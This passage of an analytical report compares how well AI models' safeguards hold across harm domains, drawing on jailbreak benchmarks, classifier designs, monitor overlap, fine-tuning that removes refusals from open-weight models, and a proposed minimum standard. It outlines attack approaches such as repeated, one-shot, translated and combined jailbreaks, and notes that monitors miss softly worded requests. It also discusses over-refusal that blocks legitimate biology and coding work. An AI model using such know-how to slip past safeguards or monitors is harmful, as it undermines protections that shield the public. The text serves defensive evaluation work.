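Much of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 came from returning nothing. Fable 5 gave some kind of reply to 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Franco recalculated the success rates using only the attempts that drew a reply:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
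| Repeated, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| One-shot, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 nearly disappears for the repeated attack but remains large for the one-shot attack.

An empty reply gives an attacker no help, so the rate for all attempts is the better measure of protection against misuse. The adjusted rate helps predict what might happen if the developer later made the model more willing to answer, because protection that came from empty replies could then disappear. But the adjusted rates aren't a clean comparison, because Fable 5 may have given empty replies to the requests that were easiest to exploit, leaving a different mix of requests from the one Opus 4.8 answered. Franco adjusts the rates by attack and not by domain, so it isn't clear how much of Fable 5's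 0.28% in cybersecurity comes from resisting attacks and how much from empty replies.

#### Limits of the judging

Fable 5 is the safest of the three models however many of the five judges have to agree that a reply is harmful, but the order of the other two depends on that number. If one judge were enough, Opus 4.8 would be the least safe, with a rate of 10.4% against 9.9% for Fable 5.1. If all five had to agree, Fable 5.1's rate would be three times that of Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four judges rated 58% to 67% harmful, so requiring four judges to agree often meant requiring all of the other four to agree.

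Franco points out that the same five judges assessed every model, so any bias they share should have little effect on the comparison between models. Using the same judges doesn't protect the comparison between domains, because judges' errors vary by subject, and nobody has checked the results against human labels on a large scale. In a small manual check, about a fifth of the confirmed successes opened with what looked like a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content, which makes such replies easy to misread.

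The test left out some of the safeguards that finished products have, such as extra filters and monitoring, which would lower the success rates in real use. But the attacks needed no human expert, and about half of the repeated attack's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step.

### Older models and other kinds of harm

Two benchmarks cover many more models, most of them older. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models with 500 prompts that human red-teamers wrote to get past safeguards. The prompts fall into three domains: CBRN plus explosives (CBRNE), political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. For each prompt, the red-teamers also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply contained specific harmful content. A model's score, from 0 to 100, is the average percentage of these questions to which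 at least two of three AI judges answered yes. The score measures how much harmful content the replies contained, so it isn't comparable to an attack success rate.

| Model | CBRNE | Political violence | Crime and finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.1 | 26.2 | 43.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.4 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5 | 41.2 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 52.7 | 60.5 |
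| Gemini 2.5 Pro (latest version) | 65.4 | 59.0 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

CBRNE was the best-protected domain on nine of the 26 models but the worst-protected on eight. Crime and finance was the worst-protected on 17, including all seven Claude models. Six of the seven open-weight models did worst on CBRNE, usually by a few points. The gap was largest on Claude Opus 4, which scored nearly three times as high for crime and finance as for CBRNE (higher scores are worse).

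Most of the models had particular difficulty with biology. One version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.2 there, higher than its CBRNE average. This can be reconciled with the UK AI Security Institute's results, because the institute's long times came from a few systems whose developers had added extra safeguards for biology, and many of the models in FORTRESS probably had much weaker ones. The biology score is also based on only 30 prompts, which the prompt writers had picked because they worked on at least some leading models. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that these writers lacked the specialist knowledge of real attackers.

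Every prompt also had a harmless version, which helps to distinguish good protection from a general reluctance to answer. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.6% of the harmless CBRNE prompts and 2.2% of the harmless crime prompts, so its much better score in CBRNE didn't come from refusing to discuss the subject. OpenAI's o3 was less precise, refusing 11.7% of harmless CBRNE prompts, compared with 3.7% for crime and finance.

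FORTRESS leaves out offensive hacking because the researchers found it hard to set an objective threshold for harm. It also uses fixed, single-message prompts, so it may miss weaknesses that appear only in longer conversations.

In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) classify harms by criminal law. Their 630 questions cover 76 types of crime, drawn mainly from California's laws and grouped into crimes against people, property, society and animals. They tried up to ten kinds of attack on 16 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and had an AI judge score the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

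The detailed results don't consistently support their summary's claim that models are more vulnerable to attacks involving harm to society than to those that directly affect individuals. Gemini models scored worst on crimes against property under most attacks. Most open-weight models did better on crimes against society and animals, while the most vulnerable ones did particularly badly on crimes against people and property. The categories also don't match those in other tests well, since hacking and money laundering both count as crimes against property.

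The strongest attacks removed most of the difference between categories, with nearly all the GPT and Gemini models reaching at least 4.5 out of 5 in all four categories. Franco also tried fixed disguises that don't adapt to the target, and they succeeded in only 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A red team can't learn much about which domain is weaker from attacks that nearly always work or nearly always fail, so it needs attacks of intermediate strength to compare domains.

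LJ-Bench also suggests that testers can miss a weak domain by sticking to familiar categories. Crimes that earlier benchmarks left out, such as human trafficking and embezzlement, generally drew more harmful replies than crimes those benchmarks covered. Scores for individual crimes are uncertain because each crime has about eight questions on average, so the pattern across the new categories is more informative than any single score.

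### Which domain is strongest and which is weakest

Biology seems to be the best-protected domain on models whose developers have invested heavily in protecting it. The UK AI Security Institute's timings, OpenAI's monitoring results and FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 all support this. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in other domains but none in the current version's biology safeguards. The FORTRESS results are a reason not to extend the conclusion about biology to every model, especially open-weight ones. Biology still isn't secure, because the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

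The weakest domain is much less predictable. In Franco's study it depends on the model and, for each model, on the attack:

| Model | Weakest domain under the repeated attack | Weakest domain under the one-shot attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Child safety (18.6%) | Cybersecurity (7.0%) |
| Fable 5 | Child safety (10.2%) | Physical safety (0.8%) |
| Fable 5.1 | Hate, harassment and discrimination (13.9%) | Criminal and economic (15.7%) |

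The result for Fable 5 under the one-shot attack rests on only seven successes, so it means little. The reversal on Opus 4.8 is much clearer. The repeated attack succeeded 139 times in child safety and 83 times in cybersecurity, while the one-shot attack succeeded 22 times in child safety and 51 times in cybersecurity. The number of requests was nearly the same in each domain. A company that had tried only one of these attacks would have sent its experts to child safety or to cybersecurity depending on which attack it tried.

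A new model version can also become safer in one domain and less safe in another, even when no one is attacking it. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-5.6 Sol write the final reply in place of GPT-5.5. The share of replies that broke its rules on sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, while the share that broke its mental health rules fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient statistical test and didn't adjust for the number of categories it checked, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance. But a company that retests only last year's weakest domain couldn't detect changes like these in other domains.

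Language could also change the ranking, since the requests in these studies are mostly in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful requests into dozens of languages and tried them on open-weight models. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama 3.3 70B complied less often in translation, with its rate falling from 13.0% in English to 5.3%. These averages combine many kinds of harm, so they don't show whether a domain that is well protected in English is also well protected in other languages.

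## Why some harm domains are better protected than others

A company that finds a weak domain needs to know why it is weak before spending money to fix it. If the domain has no classifier, the company can build one. If the existing classifier can't distinguish criminal use from legitimate use, a stricter setting will mostly block legitimate customers.

### Classifiers that cover one domain

The simplest cause is that developers build some layers for a single domain and leave the others to refusal training. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, introduced as a defence against jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is on the permitted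 side and purifying restricted chemicals is on the other. Anthropic turns the list into classifiers in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover the whole list, along with answers to them.
2. Other software translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples, and a model invents new attacks from descriptions of known ones.
3. The developers add a large stock of ordinary harmless text, so that the classifiers learn what to leave alone.
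4. They train one classifier on requests and another on answers. The second updates its score with every word fragment, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers for chemical weapons on jailbreak attempts kept out of the classifiers' training. The model refused 14% of these attempts alone and over 95% with the classifiers. Once an attacker uses a jailbreak, a domain without a classifier has roughly the protection of the model alone, even if the model refuses nearly every plain request. Franco's results fit this explanation too, since protection in cybersecurity improved sharply with Fable 5, the model for which Anthropic widened its cyber classifiers.

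Before Fable 5, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of bioweapons questions. In June 2026, Anthropic extended coverage to offensive cyber tasks in general, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 still blocked high-risk cyber tasks and most biology research.

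The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or some other cyber element, nor do they cover general financial crimes. A phishing email that installs malware is therefore in the most strictly guarded category, but one that persuades a pensioner to make a bank transfer isn't. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the activities outside this scope, but doesn't say which.

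The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that reduces both. A probe, which is a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little computing, screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computing. For a service with 10 million requests a day, additional refusals would fall from 38,000 to 5,000.

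The cheaper system seems at least as hard to break as the older design. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. But this evidence is thin, because at the older design's rate they would have found about four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

If a classifier for each domain had the same cost and refusal rate, ten of them would add about 10% to computing costs and refuse at most 0.5% of traffic. Computing cost is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a domain without a classifier. But these figures come from classifiers for weapons of mass destruction, and harmless requests may be much harder to separate from harmful ones in other domains.

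### Dual-use requests

The UK AI Security Institute suggests that domains with fewer benign applications may be easier to defend without blocking useful work. To see why, suppose that a company will accept false refusals on 0.1% of its traffic for each domain, and that some legitimate requests look exactly like harmful ones, so a filter has to treat them alike.

| | Pathogen work | Cybersecurity |
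|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests that look harmful, as a share of traffic | 0.05% | 2% |
| Share of these that the company can afford to refuse | 100% | 5% |
| Share of disguised harmful requests the filter stops | 100% | 5% |

If 40% of harmful cyber requests are openly malicious and the filter catches all of those, it stops 43% of the total. To stop the rest, the company would have to refuse 2% of all its traffic, 20 times its limit. Chemistry probably falls in between. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever legitimate look-alikes outnumber the false refusals a company will accept.

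An attacker and a hired penetration tester may ask for the same exploit. They differ in who they are and whose permission they have, and a better classifier can't solve this part of the problem because the request doesn't reliably show either. Anthropic therefore plans to block exploit development on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to known good actors. It has since opened programmes that give vetted organisations a less restricted version.

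Anthropic faced this trade-off after the Amazon report in June. It trained a new cyber classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model scored 55.8% on a coding benchmark with its public safeguards and 60.9% in the less restricted Mythos form. Part of that gap could be noise, but Anthropic expects the safeguards to lower scores because a weaker model takes over when they block a task.

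Biology has a lot of dual-use work too. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The difference may be that few users do this kind of work, while a great many write code. If a filter refused half the requests from a group responsible for 0.1% of traffic, it would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, the same as the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. So the average refusal rate can be very low even if a filter shuts out most of a profession. Part of biology's strong protection comes from blocking biologists' legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and in August 2026 it said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

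Better classifiers can still remove a lot of false refusals. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology constitution with advice from experts, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. With Fable 5.2, cyber blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, many of the earlier refusals added no protection. The cyber improvement in the previous version, Fable 5.1, is harder to interpret because Anthropic had also started allowing users to look for vulnerabilities.

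Dual use can't explain every weak domain. Child safety was the weakest domain under Franco's repeated attack on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, even though there are few legitimate reasons to ask for material that sexualises children. Some of those requests may have resembled fiction or education, but a developer that sees this pattern should check whether a layer of safeguards is missing before attributing the weakness to an unavoidable trade-off.

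A developer can check which problem it has by allowing more false refusals and measuring how many more harmful requests the filter stops. If the increase is small, the developer needs a better classifier or a way to verify users rather than a stricter setting.

### What company frameworks track

Companies tend to build dedicated safeguard layers where their own policies require them. Like the OpenAI and Google frameworks described earlier, Anthropic's policies cover only a few kinds of misuse. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers biological and chemical weapons, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks. None of the three companies lists fraud, harassment, child abuse or conventional explosives as a domain, though a severe enough case might fall under a listed one. The lists also change. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in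 July, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes updated thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research.

The link between thresholds and classifiers is well documented at Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues describe their work as part of the company's commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also lists real-time classifiers among the measures it uses to meet ASL-3, its protection standard for more dangerous models.

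A threshold also determines what a company has to prove. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could argue that a model is safe enough to release. The developer picks one class of risk and sets a limit on acceptable harm. It then pays a red team to get past the safeguards, estimates how many real attackers would put in the same effort, and tightens the safeguards before the estimated risk exceeds the limit. A developer that sets no limit for fraud has no claim about fraud to defend and less reason to pay for this work.

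Companies also build classifiers for reasons other than thresholds. Anthropic has one for distillation, which is on none of these lists of misuse domains. The company has both safety reasons and an obvious commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its model. A domain outside the frameworks may therefore still be well protected, but the company has made no public commitment to maintain that protection.

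### Effort matters more than capability

The UK AI Security Institute found little evidence that a weakly protected domain will improve by itself as models become more capable. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public red-teaming competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models can even be easier to attack, because they may understand messages that a weaker monitoring model doesn't.

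The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into them. That is plausible, but the weak correlation between a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards doesn't prove it, because other causes could also explain the differences. The institute didn't publish a measure of effort that could be compared with safeguard strength instead. It also averaged attack success over many kinds of request, so the figure describes differences between models, not between domains within one model.

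Other evidence suggests how much work it takes to defend a domain well. For the first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks, offered up to $15,000, and received an estimated 3,000 hours or more of red-teaming. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, although that prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions. The newer system received another 1,700 hours of red-teaming, and participants in an outside bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5's cyber classifiers. Nearly all of this work went into weapons of mass destruction and cyberattack. It mainly produced attack data and fixes for those domains, which may do little to protect a domain such as fraud that has no classifier.

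### Layers that fail together

A domain can have several layers and still have weak protection if they all miss the same requests. For two layers that check the same request, the share of attacks that gets past both is:

share past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past the first and second layers, and ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the failures are independent, 1% get through both. With a ρ of 0.5, that rises to 5.5%.

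Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found this kind of overlap between a model's refusals and the monitors meant to back them up. Karne rewrote each of 647 harmful requests into versions that asked for the same thing more or less directly. The model, Gemma 4 31B, answered 12 of the most direct versions and 340 of the least direct. Karne set every monitor to flag 1% of harmless conversations. On the least direct versions, the weakest text monitor caught 26% of the requests that the model refused and only 4% of those it answered. The one with the smallest gap caught 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones.

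Ordinary test scores don't show this problem. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a monitor catches 90% of those 900 but only 30% of the other 100. The monitor's overall catch rate is 84%, so a developer who assumed that the model and monitor fail independently would expect 16 harmful answers to get through, but 70 would.

In Karne's test, seven monitors together performed worse than the best one alone. A company that adds a monitor without accepting more false refusals has to make each monitor less sensitive. Under that constraint, the best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, while all seven together missed 184.

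Alotaibi and Ahmed reached a similar conclusion after testing seven defences on an older open-weight model. They attacked each defence separately and found no pair whose failures overlapped measurably less than those from two runs of the same attack on the undefended model. A guard classifier provided nearly all the protection, cutting the success rate of their main attack from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six defences made no measurable difference. False refusals, however, did accumulate. All seven defences together refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% they had predicted from the separate layers.

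Cunningham and colleagues had better results from combining layers. Their probe and classifier made less similar errors than two classifiers did, and the pair stopped more attacks than either alone. Anthropic had trained both for the same weapons domain, and both could use the model's answer. Karne instead used general-purpose monitors that mostly read only the request. Targeted training also raised the catch rate of one of Karne's monitors on answered requests from 24% to 89%.

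Karne found the same pattern in every harm category, so overlap alone doesn't explain why one domain is weaker than another. But overlap does mean a domain with only general layers may be much less safe than its list of safeguards suggests. A developer can check this by testing each monitor on only the requests the model answers, separately for each domain.

### Is uneven protection justified?

Some unevenness is deliberate, and there is a good argument for it. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5, arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Equally strict safeguards in other domains would block a very large number of legitimate requests to prevent much smaller harms.

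Suppose a false refusal costs a user $5 in lost time, and a filter refuses 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Each harmful request stopped then costs users $50,000. That is worth paying to stop a request with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $1 trillion pandemic, because the expected loss is $1 million, but it is far too much to pay to prevent a $2,000 fraud.

But the same calculation justifies up to 400 false refusals for each $2,000 fraud prevented. Fraud therefore still warrants a filter, though its lower severity is a reason to make that filter narrower than the one for biology. A filter for a common harm can also prevent a lot in total, even if it prevents little each time. The calculation assumes that a refusal prevents the harm, so the case for either filter is weaker if a fraudster or bioweapons developer can easily use another model.

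The argument from severity is weakest for domains with almost no protection. The UK AI Security Institute has seen models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak, and blocking the most blatant of those should affect legitimate users very little. Limited expert time is a better reason for the gap than computing demands or false refusals, because the people who could write a fraud constitution may be the same ones improving the biology classifier. But Sharma and colleagues designed their method so that developers could adapt it to a new threat by rewriting the constitution and generating new training data. A basic classifier for a neglected domain should therefore take much less work than the first one for weapons did.

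## How protection differs between models, and the case for a common minimum

A filter prevents less harm if the person it stops can get the same help from another model. In the summer of 2026, someone refused by one of the best-protected models could turn to a rival hosted model with weaker safeguards, or download an open-weight model and run it without safeguards. FAR.AI has tested both kinds of model and uses the results to argue for a minimum standard for all developers.

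### FAR.AI's comparison of hosted models

Timm and colleagues compared the newest models that four developers offered in mid-July 2026: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They sent each model 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five domains. Half were technical questions with dangerous content but no stated purpose, and the other half stated a harmful aim.

The candidate jailbreaks were combinations of 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. To save money, they tried each candidate on eight requests per domain, then on 24 others, and finally on all 72. A candidate counted as universal if it succeeded on at least half the requests in each of the first two rounds and at least three quarters in the last.

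| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | >$14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | >$14,000 |

The order is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the share of random candidates that were universal jailbreaks is 5.0% to 8.0% on Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% on Gemini. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either, so the two leading developers' results don't depend on a single release.

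The size of the gap is less certain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts it at over a hundredfold. Separate estimates for a single attacker who screens candidates first put the gap between Grok's cheapest domain ($102) and the lower bound for the unbroken models at about 140-fold. Without screening, the gap is about 20-fold. The lower bound depends partly on how many candidates FAR.AI tested.

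Grok's weakest domain also depends on how the cost of an attack is estimated. The announcement puts the average cost of a universal jailbreak in cyber at $24, the lowest of any domain. But in the single-attacker estimates, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains that broke, at $206. All these sums are small, so xAI has reason to fix all four domains, regardless of which is cheapest to break.

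The technical report doesn't support the announcement's further claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked across every domain. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most of the universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain.

#### Why biology held on all four models

Timm and colleagues also sent every request without a jailbreak and recorded how often the developer's system blocked it before the model wrote anything. The table averages the results from their two sets of requests.

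| Harm domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

All four developers seem to have a separate blocking layer for biology, while only Anthropic and OpenAI have an effective one for cyber. Biology was also the only domain in which the two weaker models had no universal jailbreaks. This supports the idea that dedicated layers explain much of the unevenness between domains.

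Safeguards other than a separate layer in front of the model can also work. OpenAI's system blocked almost no plain chemical requests at this stage, yet no candidate was universal in the chemical domain, so its other layers must have provided the protection. Grok's system blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, but chemical was still its cheapest domain to break by the single-attacker estimate.

An attacker using Grok 4.5 sometimes wouldn't need a jailbreak. When the researchers repeated each plain request ten times, Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 technical requests, including 7 of the 36 about radiological and nuclear threats. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one, and Fable 5 answered none.

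Protection can improve quickly in one domain without improving in others. The expert's candidates included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, which came out weeks later. In each of the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. xAI (now SpaceXAI) evidently could strengthen a domain in a single release, but did so only for biology.

#### Random search and expert search

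The expert's candidates worked far more often than the random ones, but both sets were most successful in mostly the same combinations of domain and model. Across the ten combinations for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. A company could therefore run a random search first and assign its experts to the domains that look weak.

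The two searches were more likely to agree because both used the same 67 techniques and the expert had to divide the 500 candidates evenly among 23 main strategies. An expert free to invent new attacks might find a weak domain that the random search missed.

### How a model can pass and still be broken

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing before the GPT-5.6 release. Both results can be right, for several reasons.

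FAR.AI tested only static attacks, which an attacker writes in advance and doesn't adapt to the target's replies. A person who studies each refusal can find a weakness that no fixed message exploits. FAR.AI also built its candidate attacks by recombining known techniques from a list, so it couldn't find a weakness that requires a technique missing from that list. The institute's experts develop new attacks when the known ones fail, and OpenAI gave them inside information about its safeguards.

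FAR.AI also tested later, on the released product. By then OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that the institute reported, so some of those weaknesses may no longer have existed.

If a model passes FAR.AI's test, low-effort attacks assembled from public techniques therefore probably won't work reliably against it. This is useful for judging the risk from someone who copies jailbreaks from forums, but the institute's results are a better guide to the risk from a skilled team with weeks to spend on one model.

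### Results for newer models

All four developers have since released newer models. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, publishes results for some of these models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker measures the chance that one attempt, which may include several messages, will break a model's safeguards.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
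| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 for an even chance of getting one harmful chemical answer from GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 12 for Gemini 4 Neon. On this measure, Google's model is about four times as easy to break as OpenAI's. A single harmful answer is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak, so this gap doesn't show that Google's safeguards are nearly as strong as OpenAI's.

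Biology was slightly easier to break than chemistry on all three models, the reverse of FAR.AI's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two domains' benchmarks use different requests, so a difference of about a point may not mean much. Differences between models are larger. In a November contest covering 24 models, the break rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Grok's position also varies between tests. The security company F5 ranks the newer Grok 4.7 third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, just behind two Claude models. xAI may have strengthened its safeguards since Grok 4.5, or Grok may resist F5's attacks better than FAR.AI's. A buyer comparing models should check how the same version performs in more than one test.

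Even a result for the right model version can go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts. Between early October and early November 2026, most scores barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Developers can adjust the safeguards around a hosted model at any time, so a leaderboard should give the date of each test as well as the model's name.

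### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are a different kind of alternative for a blocked attacker. FAR.AI's tests of two of them show that a high refusal rate can be weak evidence of protection.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested three jailbreaks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in domains that included CBRN, cyberattack and terrorism. When asked directly, the model refused every harmful request. With the jailbreaks, it complied at least 98% of the time in every domain. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort. The quickest was a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged.

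The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks didn't make its answers much less useful. Protection had become almost even across domains, but only because every domain was almost unprotected.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did no better. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests but up to 99.4% of requests that used one short, reusable attack. A company or regulator that tested only direct requests would have rated both models as very safe.

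Struppek and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's hosted service. The company could block the old jailbreak there by adding filters, but it could not do the same for downloaded copies.

#### Why the safeguards can't be repaired

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its parameters, so someone with a copy can train it further until it complies. *Illusory Safety* (2025), an earlier FAR.AI study, found that this kind of training could undermine refusals in an open-weight DeepSeek model and in hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could train. Developers of hosted models can inspect the training data or withdraw the training service, but developers of open-weight models can do neither once people have downloaded a copy.

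Most attackers don't need to do the training themselves, because others share versions that no longer refuse. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, calls these "abliterated" models. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone replace the old one.

Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems in the UK institute's testing. Once an unrestricted copy is available, though, the time needed for a jailbreak no longer matters. Attackers are then limited only by the computing power needed to run the model and by what the model can do.

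#### How far open-weight models trail

The UK institute estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind overall. The most detailed recent comparison is for cyber, where the gap can be much larger on some tasks than on others.

The UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in a simulated attack on a company network the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 was also far behind them at turning software vulnerabilities into working exploits, though ahead of GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work.

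A model behind the frontier can still do harm. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts.

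A test of web vulnerabilities shows a smaller gap. In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated in late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12 of 100 problems, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model about three months older. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, one fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5. Safeguards may have lowered the closed models' scores, so the test could understate their lead in ability, although an attacker would face those safeguards too.

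The lag also matters less in domains where the task is easy. A model a year behind the best can probably write a convincing phishing email, so a fraudster may lose almost nothing by switching to it. Someone trying to break into a well-defended network or make a pathogen has more reason to want the most capable model.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which covers CBRN threats, explosives and cyberattack. Version 1.0 requires reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from the listed techniques reliably gets usable help with those harms. Timm and colleagues don't claim that a passing model is secure. A failure shows that people can break the model with attacks that other developers already stop.

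They recommend several layers of protection: filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activity, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. They also advise developers to test combinations of jailbreak techniques, since a model may resist each one separately but fail against several together.

The argument for a shared minimum is that attackers can choose the model that is cheapest to break. Suppose three equally capable models cost $58, $278 and $14,000 to break, and an attacker is willing to use any of them. If the developer of the strongest model doubles its protection, the attacker can still pay $58. If the weakest model improves to match the second, the price rises to $278. The attacker has to spend $14,000 only if both weaker models match the strongest.

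This is the weakest-link principle applied to models, and it gives a company with strong safeguards a reason to care about its competitors' safeguards. The calculation assumes that attackers keep looking and know how to find the weakest model. FAR.AI notes that some attackers may give up, attempt something less harmful, or attract attention by trying several models. Strong safeguards on one model would still stop those people.

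FAR.AI also argues that the minimum is feasible because two developers already meet it. This is good evidence that developers can build such safeguards, but not that they can do so quickly, since the best ones took more than a year. Grok's improvement in biology suggests that progress in a single domain can be faster.

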